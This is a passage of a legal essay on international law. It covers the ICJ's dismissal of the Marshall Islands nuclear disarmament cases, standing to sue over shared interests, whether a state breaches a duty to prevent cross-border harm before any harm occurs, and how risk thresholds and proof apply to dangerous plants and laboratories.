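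The customary claim was weaker than the treaty claim. In its favour, the 1996 conclusion did not mention the treaty and seemed to cover every state. Judge Cançado Trindade, who dissented in all three cases, also found evidence of a customary duty in decades of General Assembly resolutions calling on all states to disarm. But the reasoning behind the 1996 conclusion came from Article VI, and several nuclear powers had regularly voted against those resolutions. A judge using Petrén's method from 1974 would ask whether the states with the weapons thought the law required them to negotiate.

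The Marshall Islands asked for declarations that each state it sued was in breach. It listed six breaches by Britain, including failing to pursue negotiations, obstructing other states' efforts to start them, and improving its nuclear forces for the indefinite future. It also asked for an order that Britain comply within one year, if necessary by itself starting negotiations on a disarmament convention. It did not ask for compensation.

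The wrong that the Marshall Islands pleaded was a failure to negotiate, together with conduct inconsistent with negotiating. None of the six alleged breaches was exposing other states to the danger of nuclear war, although that danger explains why the treaty exists. How safely a government keeps its warheads does not affect whether it meets this duty, so a careless government could comply by negotiating hard. Even a complete victory would therefore not have decided whether a state does wrong by putting others at risk of nuclear war.

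### Was there a dispute?

Britain raised five objections. It argued that no dispute existed when the Marshall Islands sued, that the other nuclear powers were absent, and that a judgment would have no practical effect. Its other two objections were that reservations in the two countries' declarations excluded the case. The judges decided only whether a dispute had existed.

The ICJ can decide only disputes. Under its older decisions, a dispute exists when two states disagree on a point of law or fact and one "positively opposes" the other's claim. This condition had been easy to meet. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Crawford* points out that neither the ICJ nor its predecessor had ever before rejected a whole case because no dispute existed when it was filed.

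The majority of the International Court of Justice held that the evidence must show that the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the applicant positively opposed its views. In principle, this must be true on the day the applicant files. The application and the arguments in court can confirm or clarify a dispute but cannot create one. Otherwise, the majority reasoned, a government would have no opportunity to react to a claim before being sued. The majority also said an applicant need not have sent a formal protest, negotiated or given notice that it meant to sue, unless one of the declarations requires it.

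The Marshall Islands had never raised disarmament with Britain directly, although senior British officials had visited the islands before the case. It relied instead on what it had said at international meetings. At a General Assembly meeting in September 2013, its foreign minister urged all nuclear-weapon states "to intensify efforts to address their responsibilities". The majority read this as encouragement because it did not mention negotiation or accuse anyone of a breach, and because asking states to intensify their efforts implies that they are already making some.

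The second statement was much stronger. In February 2014, at a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, the Marshall Islands declared that states with nuclear arsenals "are failing to fulfil their legal obligations" to negotiate. The majority still found it insufficient. Britain had not attended, the conference was about the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, and the statement criticised all nuclear powers without specifying what Britain had done wrong. The majority thought the statement too general to call for a British reply, so it inferred nothing from Britain's silence. Britain's absence cannot have mattered much, because India did attend and the same statement was also found insufficient in the case against India.

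The voting records did not help the Marshall Islands either. In December 2013 the General Assembly voted 137 to 28, with 20 abstentions, for a resolution calling for urgent compliance with legal obligations on disarmament and for negotiations on a convention. The Marshall Islands voted in favour and Britain against. The majority reasoned that a resolution may contain many propositions, and a vote does not show a state's view of each one. That is fair when a vote comes without an explanation, but the majority accepted that a state's explanation of its vote could be evidence, and it did not discuss Britain's explanations. Yusuf (2016), in *Dissenting opinion of Vice-President Yusuf*, quoted several, including one from 2012 in which Britain saw "little value" in taking disarmament negotiations outside the established bodies.

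Finally, the Marshall Islands pointed to Britain's conduct, such as renewing its nuclear weapons and insisting that this was lawful. The majority held that this conduct could not show a dispute because the Marshall Islands had never specifically complained about it.

### Eight votes to eight

The judges divided equally in the British case, and President Ronny Abraham's casting vote decided it for Britain. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016), he voted this way because he considered himself bound by the court's stricter approach to disputes, although he had expressed reservations when the court adopted it a few years earlier.

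India and Pakistan each won by nine votes to seven, according to the law firm Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*. Judge Yusuf's vote made the difference in the Indian case. He rejected the awareness test in both the British and Indian cases, but the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) on India records his view that India had consistently voted for resolutions calling for disarmament negotiations. India and the Marshall Islands therefore seemed to agree, at least in public. Britain had voted against such resolutions, so he saw the beginnings of a dispute in its case.

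Alvarez-Jimenez accused the court of giving in to the nuclear powers. The suspicion is understandable because all six judges from nuclear-armed countries voted for Britain, but the votes don't show why any particular judge did so. The Japanese and Italian judges also voted for Britain, and Abraham gave a legal reason that would have applied equally to a case unrelated to nuclear weapons.

### What the dissenters thought

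Crawford, Robinson and Yusuf all argued that the majority had invented the awareness test. The majority cited two earlier judgments, one from 2011 and one issued in March 2016, after the written arguments in this case had closed. The dissenters read those judgments as mentioning awareness only as a fact about the particular case. For example, the court wrote that Colombia knew of Nicaragua's objections, but it did not say that Nicaragua would have lost if Colombia had not known. Judge Owada replied that awareness was the common element in the earlier cases, because it turns a mere disagreement into a legal dispute.

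Yusuf also found the test inconsistent. The majority did not require notice, but he asked how a state could become aware of a claim except through "some sort of notice". He thought it strange for judges to look into the consciousness of a state.

Robinson would have found a dispute even under the majority's test. He was sure that the Nayarit statement had reached the British Foreign Office by the next day. He did not think it mattered that the statement named no state, because only nine states have nuclear weapons and their identities are well known. Crawford added that some disputes are multilateral. In his view, if many states have argued for years over what Article VI requires, and a small state openly joins one side, it should not have to establish a separate dispute with each state on the other.

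Crawford and Yusuf accepted that an application cannot create a dispute from nothing, but they differed from the majority over how much of a dispute must exist beforehand. Robinson went further and thought that what the parties say in court can itself establish a dispute. By 2016 Britain had told the court that the allegations were "manifestly unfounded", so the two governments plainly disagreed.

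The dissenters' argument is more convincing. It is reasonable to protect a government from a surprise lawsuit, but as Robinson pointed out, a court can do that through its rules of procedure. Dismissing the case two years later, after both sides had argued it at length, did not protect anyone from surprise.

### Judging one nuclear power without the others

Judge Tomka agreed with the dissenters that a dispute existed but still voted to end the British case, so the vote was nine to seven against proceeding. He thought the court could not sensibly assess Britain's disarmament efforts without hearing from the other nuclear powers, because each nuclear power decides what to give up based on the others' positions.

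This is a serious difficulty for the fourth position, because several states often create a global danger together. Under a principle from the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954, the ICJ will not decide a claim if it would first have to decide whether an absent state had broken the law. Tomka was concerned that the court would lack the information to judge Britain fairly, but he did not rely on that principle. Crawford thought the principle might limit the consequences of a judgment against Britain, but he also thought a state could break a duty to negotiate by its own conduct.

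Both of them may be right about different parts of the claim. A court could hardly blame Britain alone because no disarmament convention exists. But it could decide whether Britain had refused to take part in talks, much as the *Lac Lanoux* arbitrators were ready to look for unjustified delays or a systematic refusal to consider proposals. Britain had declined to attend a United Nations working group on disarmament negotiations in 2013. Its defence would have been that it preferred to disarm step by step through existing bodies, and a court could have weighed that defence without hearing from Russia. (The difficulty does not arise for a single laboratory with a single host.)

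The ICJ did not rule on whether Britain, India or Pakistan had broken a duty to negotiate, whether that duty exists in customary law, or whether the Marshall Islands was entitled to enforce it. Nor did it rule on whether exposure to nuclear risk gives a state a claim, a question no party had asked it to decide.

### The chance to sue again

Robinson noted that the Marshall Islands could in theory file the same case again the next day, since Britain was now certainly aware of it. Owada also thought a new application might escape the objection, but the Marshall Islands did not file one.

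In February 2017 Britain changed its declaration to exclude disputes about nuclear weapons unless all the other nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consent to jurisdiction and take part. The declaration now also excludes any claim for which the claimant has not given six months' written notice. The Marshall Islands could have cured the defect in its case with a single letter in 2014, and because it didn't, it lost its access to the court.

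Tomka had foreseen something like this, warning that if a state had to give notice before suing, the defendant might withdraw its consent to jurisdiction before the case began.

### Standing without special injury

Crawford thought it settled that a state can sue over an obligation in which it has no particular material interest. In 1966, however, the ICJ dismissed a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought against South Africa over apartheid in South West Africa (now Namibia), because they had no legal right or interest of their own in the matter. The President's casting vote decided that case too. The court moved away from this approach four years later in *Barcelona Traction*, but it did not let a state sue on the newer basis until much later.

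The leading early case is *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012). Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute or extradite Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad whom victims accused of torture. The judges held that all parties to the Convention against Torture share an interest in seeing the others comply, so any party can sue another over a breach. They did not decide whether the Belgian nationality of some complainants gave Belgium a special interest.

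The Gambia, a West African country thousands of miles from Myanmar, had even less connection with the events in its case. It accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar argued that only a specially affected state could sue, and that Bangladesh, where hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled, was the natural claimant. In 2022 the ICJ rejected this argument by fifteen votes to one. It held that every party to the Genocide Convention has a common interest in preventing genocide and can sue even if a neighbouring state is more affected.

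The court has continued to allow cases by states that were not directly injured by the alleged breach. In 2023 it let Canada and the Netherlands proceed, at least provisionally, against Syria over torture. In January 2024 it ordered provisional measures in South Africa's genocide case against Israel. Israel had not challenged South Africa's standing at that stage.

These cases help a state that complains of a danger to everyone, but they all rely on treaties that protect a common interest and let the parties take each other to the ICJ. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause that lets them do so. *Marshall Islands Judgments and Multilateral Disputes at the World Court* quotes the ICJ's 2006 ruling, in a case between Congo and Rwanda, that a norm's *erga omnes* character and consent to jurisdiction are "two different things". Sudan's case accusing the United Arab Emirates of complicity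 in genocide also failed on jurisdiction. The ICJ removed it from its list in May 2025 because the Emirates had never accepted the relevant clause.

A claim in customary law is also less certain. If the 2025 climate opinion's finding on duties owed to all states extends to pandemic viruses, a distant country could bring a claim over a reckless laboratory without first proving that the virus would reach it. No state has yet won a case of this kind.

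### How the awareness test has worked since

Myanmar also relied on the Marshall Islands judgments. It argued that a dispute exists only if both states know they hold opposite views, and that it had never answered The Gambia's accusations. The ICJ unanimously rejected this argument in 2022, because a government could otherwise prevent any dispute by staying silent.

The Gambia had prepared better than the Marshall Islands. Its vice-president told the General Assembly in September 2019 that it was ready to take the Rohingya issue to the ICJ. Two days later Myanmar's representative criticised the United Nations investigation behind the accusations. On 11 October The Gambia sent Myanmar a diplomatic note alleging breaches of the Genocide Convention. Myanmar did not reply, and The Gambia sued a month later. The judges held that such grave accusations required a response, and that Myanmar's silence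 could count as a rejection.

The South African case suggests that the interval can be even shorter. South Africa sent Israel a note on 21 December 2023 and sued eight days later. Israel complained that it had not had a reasonable chance to respond. The judges found enough evidence of a dispute for provisional measures, relying on South Africa's public accusations and Israel's published denial.

So the test survives, but a prepared claimant can meet it within weeks. A warning about a risk needs more care than an accusation of genocide, because governments are used to hearing appeals for greater safety that accuse nobody of anything. Before it sues, a threatened state should put the following on record:

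- **The defendant and its conduct.** The state should write directly to the government concerned and identify what it has done or failed to do, such as licensing a particular laboratory without an inspection. A general warning about dangerous research would repeat the mistake at Nayarit.
- **An allegation of breach.** It should write that the government is already breaking the law. To urge greater efforts is not enough, as the statement of September 2013 showed.
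- **Every legal basis.** Belgium's notes to Senegal mentioned only the Convention against Torture, so the ICJ found no dispute over Belgium's separate claim in customary law. A state that relies both on its own exposure and on a duty owed to all should write so.
- **What it wants.** Article 43 of the Articles on State Responsibility lets a claimant specify what the other state should do to stop the breach, and what reparation it seeks. The ICJ held that this article does not govern its jurisdiction, but a precise demand makes the disagreement hard to miss.
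- **A date for the reply.** The claimant should keep any answer, and note the absence of one. It can also repeat the accusation at a meeting that the defendant attends, and explain its votes there.

The claimant should read the defendant's declaration before sending anything. Britain's lawyers told the court in 2016 that acute urgency and the gravity of the conduct might sometimes make up for a lack of notice, and Crawford agreed. But Britain's current declaration requires six months' notice, with no exception for emergencies, and lets Britain change its terms with immediate effect. A state that feared an imminent accident in Britain would have to wait half a year to sue, and could lose access to the court in the meantime.

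## Whether a duty to prevent harm can be broken before harm occurs

A threatened state that accuses its neighbour of already breaking the law needs a duty that the neighbour can break before anything goes wrong. The duty of prevention is the obvious candidate, but lawyers disagree about when a state breaches it. They read the duty in three ways:

- **The harm reading.** A state breaches the duty only when significant harm reaches another state.
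- **The procedural reading.** A state can breach its duties to assess a risk, notify and consult without any harm, but it breaches the duty of prevention itself only when harm occurs.
- **The diligence reading.** A state breaches the duty of prevention as soon as it fails to take reasonable care, whatever happens afterwards.

### The rule in Article 14(3)

The harm reading relies on Article 14(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility. When an obligation requires a state "to prevent a given event", the breach occurs when the event occurs and lasts for as long as the event continues. Suppose a government has to protect a foreign embassy from attack and sends all the guards home for a week. If nobody attacks the embassy, the government has been careless, but under this rule it has not breached its duty to prevent an attack.

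Article 14(3) is not limited to duties of result, so a supporter of the diligence reading cannot avoid it on that ground. In its commentary, the International Law Commission wrote that obligations of prevention are usually "best efforts obligations", meaning duties of conduct, and gave as an example the duty in *Trail Smelter* to prevent damage by air pollution. The Commission therefore had both reasonable care and cross-border pollution in mind when it tied the breach to the event.

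A more promising argument starts from the purpose of Article 14, which is to determine how long a breach lasts. The Commission used *Trail Smelter* to show that a breach continues for as long as the pollution does. It was not considering a smelter that was run recklessly but happened to cause no harm. Its first draft, adopted in 1978, recognised a breach "only if" the state failed to prevent the event, but the 2001 text omits the word "only". Article 14(3) fixes when a duty to prevent an event is breached, but it cannot settle whether a particular duty is of that kind, because the Articles contain only secondary rules.

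One could also accept Article 14(3) and still find a breach before harm occurs. Article 3 of the Articles on Prevention also covers minimising risk, so one could argue that an excessive risk is itself something a state must prevent, and that the relevant event has happened once the risk exists. Sulyok (2025) takes a similar view in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, writing that states breach the duty if they cause significant harm "or a foreseeable risk thereof". The argument is almost too convenient, because one could redescribe nearly any duty of prevention this way, but it has at least some basis in the wording of Article 3.

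### Genocide and the moment of breach

The harm reading, under which a state breaches a duty to prevent harm only if the harm occurs, gets much of its support from the ICJ's adoption of it in *Bosnia v. Serbia*. Bosnia and Herzegovina sued under the Genocide Convention, which requires its parties to prevent and punish genocide. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than seven thousand Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. In February 2007, the court found that Serbia had not committed genocide there, but held by twelve votes to three that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent it.

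The judges described the duty to prevent genocide as a duty of conduct, which requires a state to use all the means reasonably available to it. They expected more of a state with more influence over the likely perpetrators. Serbia had a great deal of influence over the Bosnian Serbs and had done nothing. It could not have defended itself by showing that its efforts would have failed. The duty to act arose as soon as Serbia learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The judges thought it would be absurd for the duty to begin only once the killing had started.

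The judges nevertheless held that a state can be responsible for breaching this duty only if somebody commits genocide or one of the related crimes in the Convention, such as attempt or incitement. If nobody does, a state that could have acted but did nothing is not responsible afterwards. The judges cited Article 14(3) for this and called it a general rule.

The duty binds a state from the moment it knows of the risk, but the state breaches it only when the harm occurs, and it may have been unable to stop that harm. It is a little strange that a state's responsibility can therefore depend on an event that its own conduct did not affect.

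There are reasons not to extend this to dangerous laboratories and factories. The judges wrote that they were not laying down general law for every duty of states to prevent something. Serbia failed to restrain other people in another country, whereas a state of origin can license and inspect the activity on its own territory. It would also be odd to uphold an accusation as exceptionally grave as failing to prevent genocide when no genocide had occurred, while a state can sensibly be accused of failing to inspect a chemical plant that has not exploded. But the judges did use the words "general rule", and any government that faced a claim over a mere risk would quote them.

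Even on this approach, the duty has some use before the event, because a court can order a state to perform it without first finding a breach. In April 1993, more than two years before Srebrenica, the ICJ ordered Yugoslavia (as Serbia and Montenegro then called themselves) to do everything in its power to prevent genocide.

### Carelessness and luck

The argument for the diligence reading is that a state that owes reasonable care breaches its duty as soon as it is careless, and whether anyone gets hurt is largely luck. If two governments each ignore a badly run chemical plant for ten years and only one plant leaks, then on the harm reading only that plant's government has done wrong, although both behaved the same way.

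A defender of the harm reading can point to domestic law. In English negligence law, for example, carelessness alone is not enough to claim damages. A pedestrian cannot sue a speeding driver for negligence if the car missed and caused no injury, and few people find this unjust.

Domestic legal systems can make private claims wait for damage because police, inspectors, regulators and prosecutors deal with carelessness that has not yet hurt anyone. The police can fine a careless driver, for example, even if there was no accident. No such officials supervise governments, so if a neighbouring state cannot complain about a recklessly run plant before it leaks, usually nobody can.

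The International Law Commission's standard of "a good Government" leaves room for ordinary mistakes, so under the diligence reading one missed inspection would not normally be a breach. That leeway should ease the fair, practical concern that this reading would have international judges auditing foreign safety inspectors.

In *Prevention Obligations in International Environmental Law* (2013), Plakokefalos argued that the procedural duties have two functions. They are duties in their own right, so a state can breach the duty to notify by not notifying. They are also criteria for deciding whether a state has exercised due diligence. On this account, a state that never assesses a dangerous project breaches the duty to assess and also gives its neighbour good evidence that it has not taken care. He therefore thought that the judges in *Pulp Mills* had rather artificially separated the procedural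 duties from the duty to protect the river.

He also considered the procedural duties weak under customary law, because their content nearly always favours the state of origin or gives it the last word. If he is right, it matters a great deal whether a threatened state can also invoke the wider duty of care. A case that might have settled the matter was already pending when he wrote.

### A road beside the San Juan

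In December 2010 Costa Rica began to build a road along its border with Nicaragua without first assessing how it might affect the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua. The two countries were already disputing territory at the river's mouth. Costa Rica planned nearly 160 kilometres of road, 108 of them along the river. Nicaragua sued a year later, complaining that soil from the construction works was washing into the river.

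The judgment, the International Court of Justice's *Certaines activités et construction d'une route* (2015), also covers Costa Rica's own case about Nicaraguan dredging in the same river. In the road case, the judges first asked whether the project had carried a risk of significant harm at the end of 2010, and decided that it had. About half of the riverside stretch lay within 100 metres of the bank, and in places the road came within five metres. Much of it ran over slopes, almost a quarter crossed land that had been forest, and storms or earthquakes could send more soil into the river. Protected wetlands also lay nearby.

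Costa Rica's lawyers said officials had made a preliminary assessment and found no significant risk, but they produced no evidence of one. Costa Rica also relied on an emergency decree that excused it from an assessment under its own law. The judges replied that a domestic exemption could not remove an international duty. They also did not accept that there was an emergency, because the road would take years to build and Costa Rica had issued the decree after work began. Finally, Costa Rica pointed to several environmental studies from 2012 onwards, but these examined the effects of stretches it had already built, and the duty was to evaluate the risk beforehand. The judges found unanimously that Costa Rica had broken general international law.

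The International Court of Justice then turned to what it called the substantive obligations, and described the "core question" as whether the road had caused Nicaragua significant harm. It concluded that the road had not. On the figures before the court, the road contributed at most 2 per cent of the sediment in a river that naturally carried a lot of it, and Nicaragua had not proved significant damage to fish, water quality or navigation. Nicaragua also argued that the road created a risk of future harm, since lorries might spill toxic cargo into the river. The court called this argument speculative and added that it failed "to show any harm".

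That last phrase is a problem for the diligence reading. An argument about future risk will always fail to show harm, so if harm is what a claimant must show, the argument can never succeed. (Nicaragua also called the deposits of soil in its river "physical invasions" of its territory, which resembles Australia's complaint about fall-out. The judges found this unconvincing, because Costa Rica had exercised no authority on Nicaraguan territory.)

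The judges declared that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the road, and they considered this declaration appropriate satisfaction for Nicaragua. They refused Nicaragua's other requests. They saw no need for an order to stop the wrongful conduct, because the missing assessment was not affecting Nicaragua's rights and was unlikely to. Restoring the land would have been the wrong remedy for a failure to assess, and compensation required material damage. They also declined to order an assessment before any future development, because they assumed that Costa Rica would obey the law.

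The judgment is hard to reconcile with the harm reading, because Costa Rica broke a customary duty whose purpose is to prevent harm, even though Nicaragua proved no significant harm. Article 14(3) probably does not apply, because the duty to assess requires a state to carry out a study, not to prevent an event. But anyone who accepts that argument has adopted the procedural reading.

The judgment supports the procedural reading less than it first seems to. Nicaragua won on procedure and lost on substance, but its main substantive allegation was that Costa Rica had breached an obligation not to cause significant harm. The judges found no such harm and dismissed the claim. Nicaragua also accused the road builders of disregarding basic engineering principles by clearing forest and leaving unstable slopes near the river, but the judges never decided whether the builders had been careless in a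 way that would have breached a duty of care. So the judgment shows that a state does not breach a duty not to cause harm if it causes none, which nobody disputes. It is less clear that the judges rejected a separate breach through careless construction.

### What the judges added separately

Judge Joan Donoghue of the United States voted for the finding against Costa Rica but explained it differently. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Donoghue* (2015), she wrote that the governing rule is a duty of due diligence that applies to every phase of a project, from planning to monitoring after completion. A state that fails to exercise due diligence in the planning phase can be responsible "even in the absence of material damage". In her view, this was why Costa Rica could be in breach without proof of harm to Nicaragua. If carelessness later causes harm, the state has breached the same duty but must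 also make good the damage. She therefore saw little use in dividing the duties into procedural and substantive.

Her opinion is the best judicial support for the diligence reading, partly because she was not confident that state practice supported a separate customary rule requiring environmental assessments. If there is no such rule, Costa Rica can only have broken the duty of diligence itself, and all the judges found a breach without harm.

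Two limits on her opinion matter for catastrophic risks. Her explicit statement about responsibility without damage concerns the planning phase, although her reasoning seems to apply equally to a state that plans a project well and then runs it badly. And she set aside ultra-hazardous activities and private activities that are not attributable to the state. Those are the two categories into which a privately run laboratory working on lethal viruses would most likely fall. (One would expect the duty of care to be stricter for ultra-hazardous work, but she did not write that.)

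John Dugard, the judge whom Costa Rica had appointed for the case, reached a similar result by opposite reasoning. In *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard* (2015), he treated the duty to assess as an independent rule of custom. If the duty is only part of due diligence, he argued, a state can claim years later that because no harm has occurred, there was never much of a risk and it had no duty to assess. He thought the majority had made this mistake in the dredging case, where it found that Nicaragua had not needed to assess the cross-border effects of its dredging, partly because of what experts concluded afterwards. Dugard wanted courts to judge the risk as it stood when the state planned the project, even if the project later proves harmless.

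The concern about hindsight is valid, but addressing it does not require a separate duty. A court can judge whether a government took reasonable care by what the government knew or should have known at the time. Individuals are already judged this way. For example, a surgeon who operates drunk has been careless even if the patient recovers.

The international lawyer Jutta Brunnée had taught for years that the procedural duties were both independent rules and part of the duty of prevention, but the ICJ's 2015 judgment made her less sure of the court's view. In *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, she reads the judgment as separating a duty to take diligent steps to prevent harm, which the court handles through the procedural rules, from a duty to take diligent steps not to cause harm. She considers it clearly correct that a state cannot breach the duty not to cause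 harm merely by being careless, but notes that environmental lawyers have commonly regarded a procedural failure as a breach of the duty of prevention too, even when no harm follows.

### A plant that never fails

The differences are easier to see in an example. A company builds a plant near a border, upwind of a foreign town, and stores forty tonnes of a poisonous gas there. It never applies for a licence. The government learns of the plant within a year but never assesses the danger, warns the neighbouring state, sends an inspector or takes any other action. The tanks slowly rust, and after twenty years the company closes the plant without any gas ever having escaped.

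On the harm reading, the government has never breached its duty to prevent harm. If the neighbour discovers the plant in the tenth year, it can protest and ask for talks, but it cannot truthfully allege a breach of that duty. If a tank had burst in the eleventh year, the breach would have occurred that day, even though the government was only doing what it had done for a decade.

On the procedural reading, the government is probably in breach because it never assessed the risk. This is not certain, since the company never asked for permission.

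The International Court of Justice placed the duty to assess on the state pursuing the activity, and Costa Rica was building the road itself. A government that never authorised a plant could argue that it had no project to assess. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would leave a government better off with no licensing system than with a bad one. The permit requirement in Article 6 of the Articles on Prevention would rule out the argument, if it is part of customary international law.

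The duty to notify raises a similar difficulty because it follows an assessment. The judges found that Costa Rica had made no assessment, so they saw no need to examine notification. A government might therefore avoid the duty to tell anyone about a danger by not finding out about it. Donoghue objected to this rigid sequence. Only Nicaragua could take samples from its own river or authorise Costa Rica to do so, and she did not see how Costa Rica could have assessed the road properly without asking Nicaragua first.

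On the diligence reading, the government is in breach once it knows, or should know, about the plant and fails to take reasonable measures. The breach continues until it acts or the danger ends. In the tenth year, the neighbour can complain about the rusting tanks as well as the missing documents.

In a different version of the case, the government licenses the plant after a thorough assessment, notifies the neighbour and consults it for six months. It then receives yearly reports that the tanks are rusting and does nothing about them. The government has not breached its duty on the harm reading, and probably not on the procedural reading either, because it assessed the risk, notified and consulted the neighbour, and even monitored the plant. Only the diligence reading makes its conduct wrongful before the gas escapes. This version matters more for catastrophic risks, because a government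 with a competent legal department will seldom miss a procedural step.

### Which reading has the better support

Sulyok writes about solar radiation modification, cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody has yet deployed it on a large scale, and it might disrupt monsoons or damage the ozone layer. She divides the duty of prevention into a backward-looking part, about repairing harm, and a forward-looking part, which applies before harm occurs. She considers both binding, but reports that no court or tribunal has yet found a breach of the forward-looking part without material harm.

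Sulyok is right if the duty to assess is separate from the duty of prevention. If it is part of that duty, as Donoghue thought, then the ICJ found a breach of the duty of prevention before harm in its 2015 road judgment. Sulyok also cites *Bosnia v. Serbia* for the point that a state cannot satisfy a duty to prevent something in which it actively takes part. This supports a claim against a government that knowingly causes harm, but the same judgment contains the strongest passage against finding a breach before harm occurs.

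Other authority favours the diligence reading. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal advised on the duties of states that sponsor mining in the deep ocean. As Brunnée recounts, the chamber held that due diligence applies even where the science is incomplete, and that a state would not meet its obligation if it disregarded plausible indications of risk. The chamber also noted that under customary law a state can be liable for failing to meet its obligations even if no material damage results. (The treaty on seabed mining was an exception, because it made a sponsoring state's liability depend on damage.)

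In its climate opinion of July 2025, the ICJ accepted that a state's failure to prevent harm can be wrongful even if it causes no damage. It left proof of causation to the reparation stage. This is very close to what Donoghue had written ten years earlier. But the General Assembly had asked about the consequences for states that had already caused significant harm to the climate, so the judges did not have to apply the principle to a danger that had hurt nobody.

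On balance, the authorities now support the diligence reading, but the procedural reading is the safer basis for a claim. A state has won a unanimous ruling on a failure to assess without proving significant harm, but no state has yet won at the ICJ on a general failure of care that caused no harm. The harm reading still applies mainly to duties like the one in the Genocide Convention and to claims that a state has caused harm. A threatened state should therefore plead the missing assessment first and the lack of care as a separate breach. It should also avoid Nicaragua's wording, because a state that accuses its neighbour of causing significant harm will have to prove that harm.

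## How much risk is enough, and how it is proved

A state that fails to assess an activity's risks commits a breach only if the activity was dangerous enough to require an assessment. Costa Rica's road was dangerous enough, but Nicaragua's dredging was not. A threatened state therefore has to show how dangerous its neighbour's activity is, usually with much less information than the neighbour has.

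### The definition of risk

Article 2 of the Articles on Prevention defines the relevant risks to include a high probability of significant transboundary harm and a low probability of disastrous transboundary harm. The International Law Commission explained in its commentary that the threshold depends on the combined effect of an accident's probability and magnitude. It borrowed this idea from a 1990 United Nations code on accidental pollution of shared rivers and lakes.

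Risks between these two also count, such as a one-in-ten chance of poisoning a town's water supply. The Commission chose the word "includes" to show that it was describing a spectrum. But it excluded a very low probability of merely significant harm, because it did not want the duty of prevention to cover virtually every activity.

"Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real, objectively measurable effect on something like health, property or farming. The Commission accepted that the term also involves a value judgement, which can change over time. A million deaths would clearly be significant, so for a catastrophe the difficulty is deciding how probable the harm must be. The Commission attached no number to "high", "low" or "very low" probability.

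Under the Commission's test, whether a risk exists depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known at the time. A government that sincerely believes its laboratory is safe may therefore still be running a risk in the legal sense. An accident that no informed person could have foreseen does not prove that there was a risk. The assessment can also change while the activity continues, as in the Commission's example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake.

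In a June 2001 draft of the commentary, the International Law Commission explained that it had not listed the dangerous activities because technology was changing fast enough to make any list out of date, and because the risk usually depends on how and where people carry out the activity. The lack of a list helps a state that fears something new, because the state does not have to fit the danger into an existing category.

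### Two dangers in numbers

Suppose a chemical plant has a 50% chance, over its working life, of an accident that would kill 200 people across the border, and a laboratory has a 0.1% chance, over the same period, of releasing a virus that would kill 10 million. The expected loss (probability times deaths) is 100 deaths for the plant and 10,000 for the laboratory. By this measure the laboratory is a hundred times worse, although it will almost certainly never release the virus. Both dangers seem to fall within Article 2.

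The plant's figure might come from the record of similar plants. The laboratory's figure is more likely to come from experts, who may disagree widely:

| Danger | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | 50% | 200 | 100 |
| Laboratory, lowest estimate | 0.001% | 10 million | 100 |
| Laboratory, middle estimate | 0.1% | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Laboratory, highest estimate | 5% | 10 million | 500,000 |

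The laboratory is no worse than the plant on the lowest estimate and 5,000 times worse on the highest. Averaging the three estimates gives different results depending on the method. The ordinary average is 1.7%, which gives 170,000 expected deaths. The geometric mean, which statisticians often prefer when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, is about 0.08%, which gives roughly 8,000. No rule of international law favours either method.

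The size of a risk also depends on the period it covers. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 3% over thirty years, so a host state that quotes the annual figure and a neighbour that quotes the thirty-year figure can both be right.

The Commission adopted no formula for combining probability and harm, so an expected-loss test is not itself the law, even though the phrase "combined effect" suggests multiplying the two. There are also good reasons not to read such a formula into Article 2. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people has an expected loss of eight deaths, and someone can describe a chance like that for almost any new technology. A formula would therefore bring back the problem the Commission was trying to avoid.

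Multiplying probability by deaths also gives the plant and the laboratory the same result on the lowest estimate, although a country can recover from 200 deaths and may not survive 10 million. The threshold only determines whether the duty of prevention applies. What the host must then do also depends on the costs and benefits listed in Article 10. In the road case, the judges never calculated a probability.

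The arithmetic is still a useful check on intuition, because a host that dismisses a 0.1% risk as negligible should have to explain why it is dismissing 10,000 expected deaths.

### Who has to prove what

In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice applied the usual rule that whoever asserts a fact must prove it. Argentina had suggested, as a fallback, that the river treaty placed an equal burden on each side, so that Argentina would have to show that the mill was harmful and Uruguay that it was harmless. The court found nothing in the treaty to support this, but it did expect a defendant to provide evidence that only the defendant has. The court can ask a government for documents and take formal note of a refusal, but it cannot seize the documents.

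The rule applies to both sides, which helps a threatened state. If the host claims that it assessed the laboratory, it has to produce the assessment, as Costa Rica failed to do. But the neighbour has to prove that there was enough risk to require one.

International courts have no single standard of proof. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal wanted clear and convincing evidence of injury. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the judges required a high level of certainty before finding that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, because the accusation was so serious. Failing to inspect a laboratory is a less grave accusation, so a court would probably demand less. (For interim protection in 1973, it was enough that the evidence did not exclude possible damage.)

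Whatever the standard of proof is, it applies to the risk, not the accident. Suppose a court wants to be 90% sure before it rules against the host. The neighbour has to make the court 90% sure that the chance of the virus escaping is large enough to matter, and that chance might be only 0.1%. It does not have to show that an escape is 90% likely. The host's lawyers will be tempted to blur this distinction by arguing that the claim is unproven because an accident is unlikely.

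The duty to assess has the lowest threshold. Uruguay accepted that it had to assess possible harm in Argentina, but not "remote or purely speculative risks". The judges did not adopt that phrase, and required only a risk that the project "may have" a significant effect across the border. A low threshold makes sense because an assessment is meant to find out how large the risk is.

### When the experts disagree

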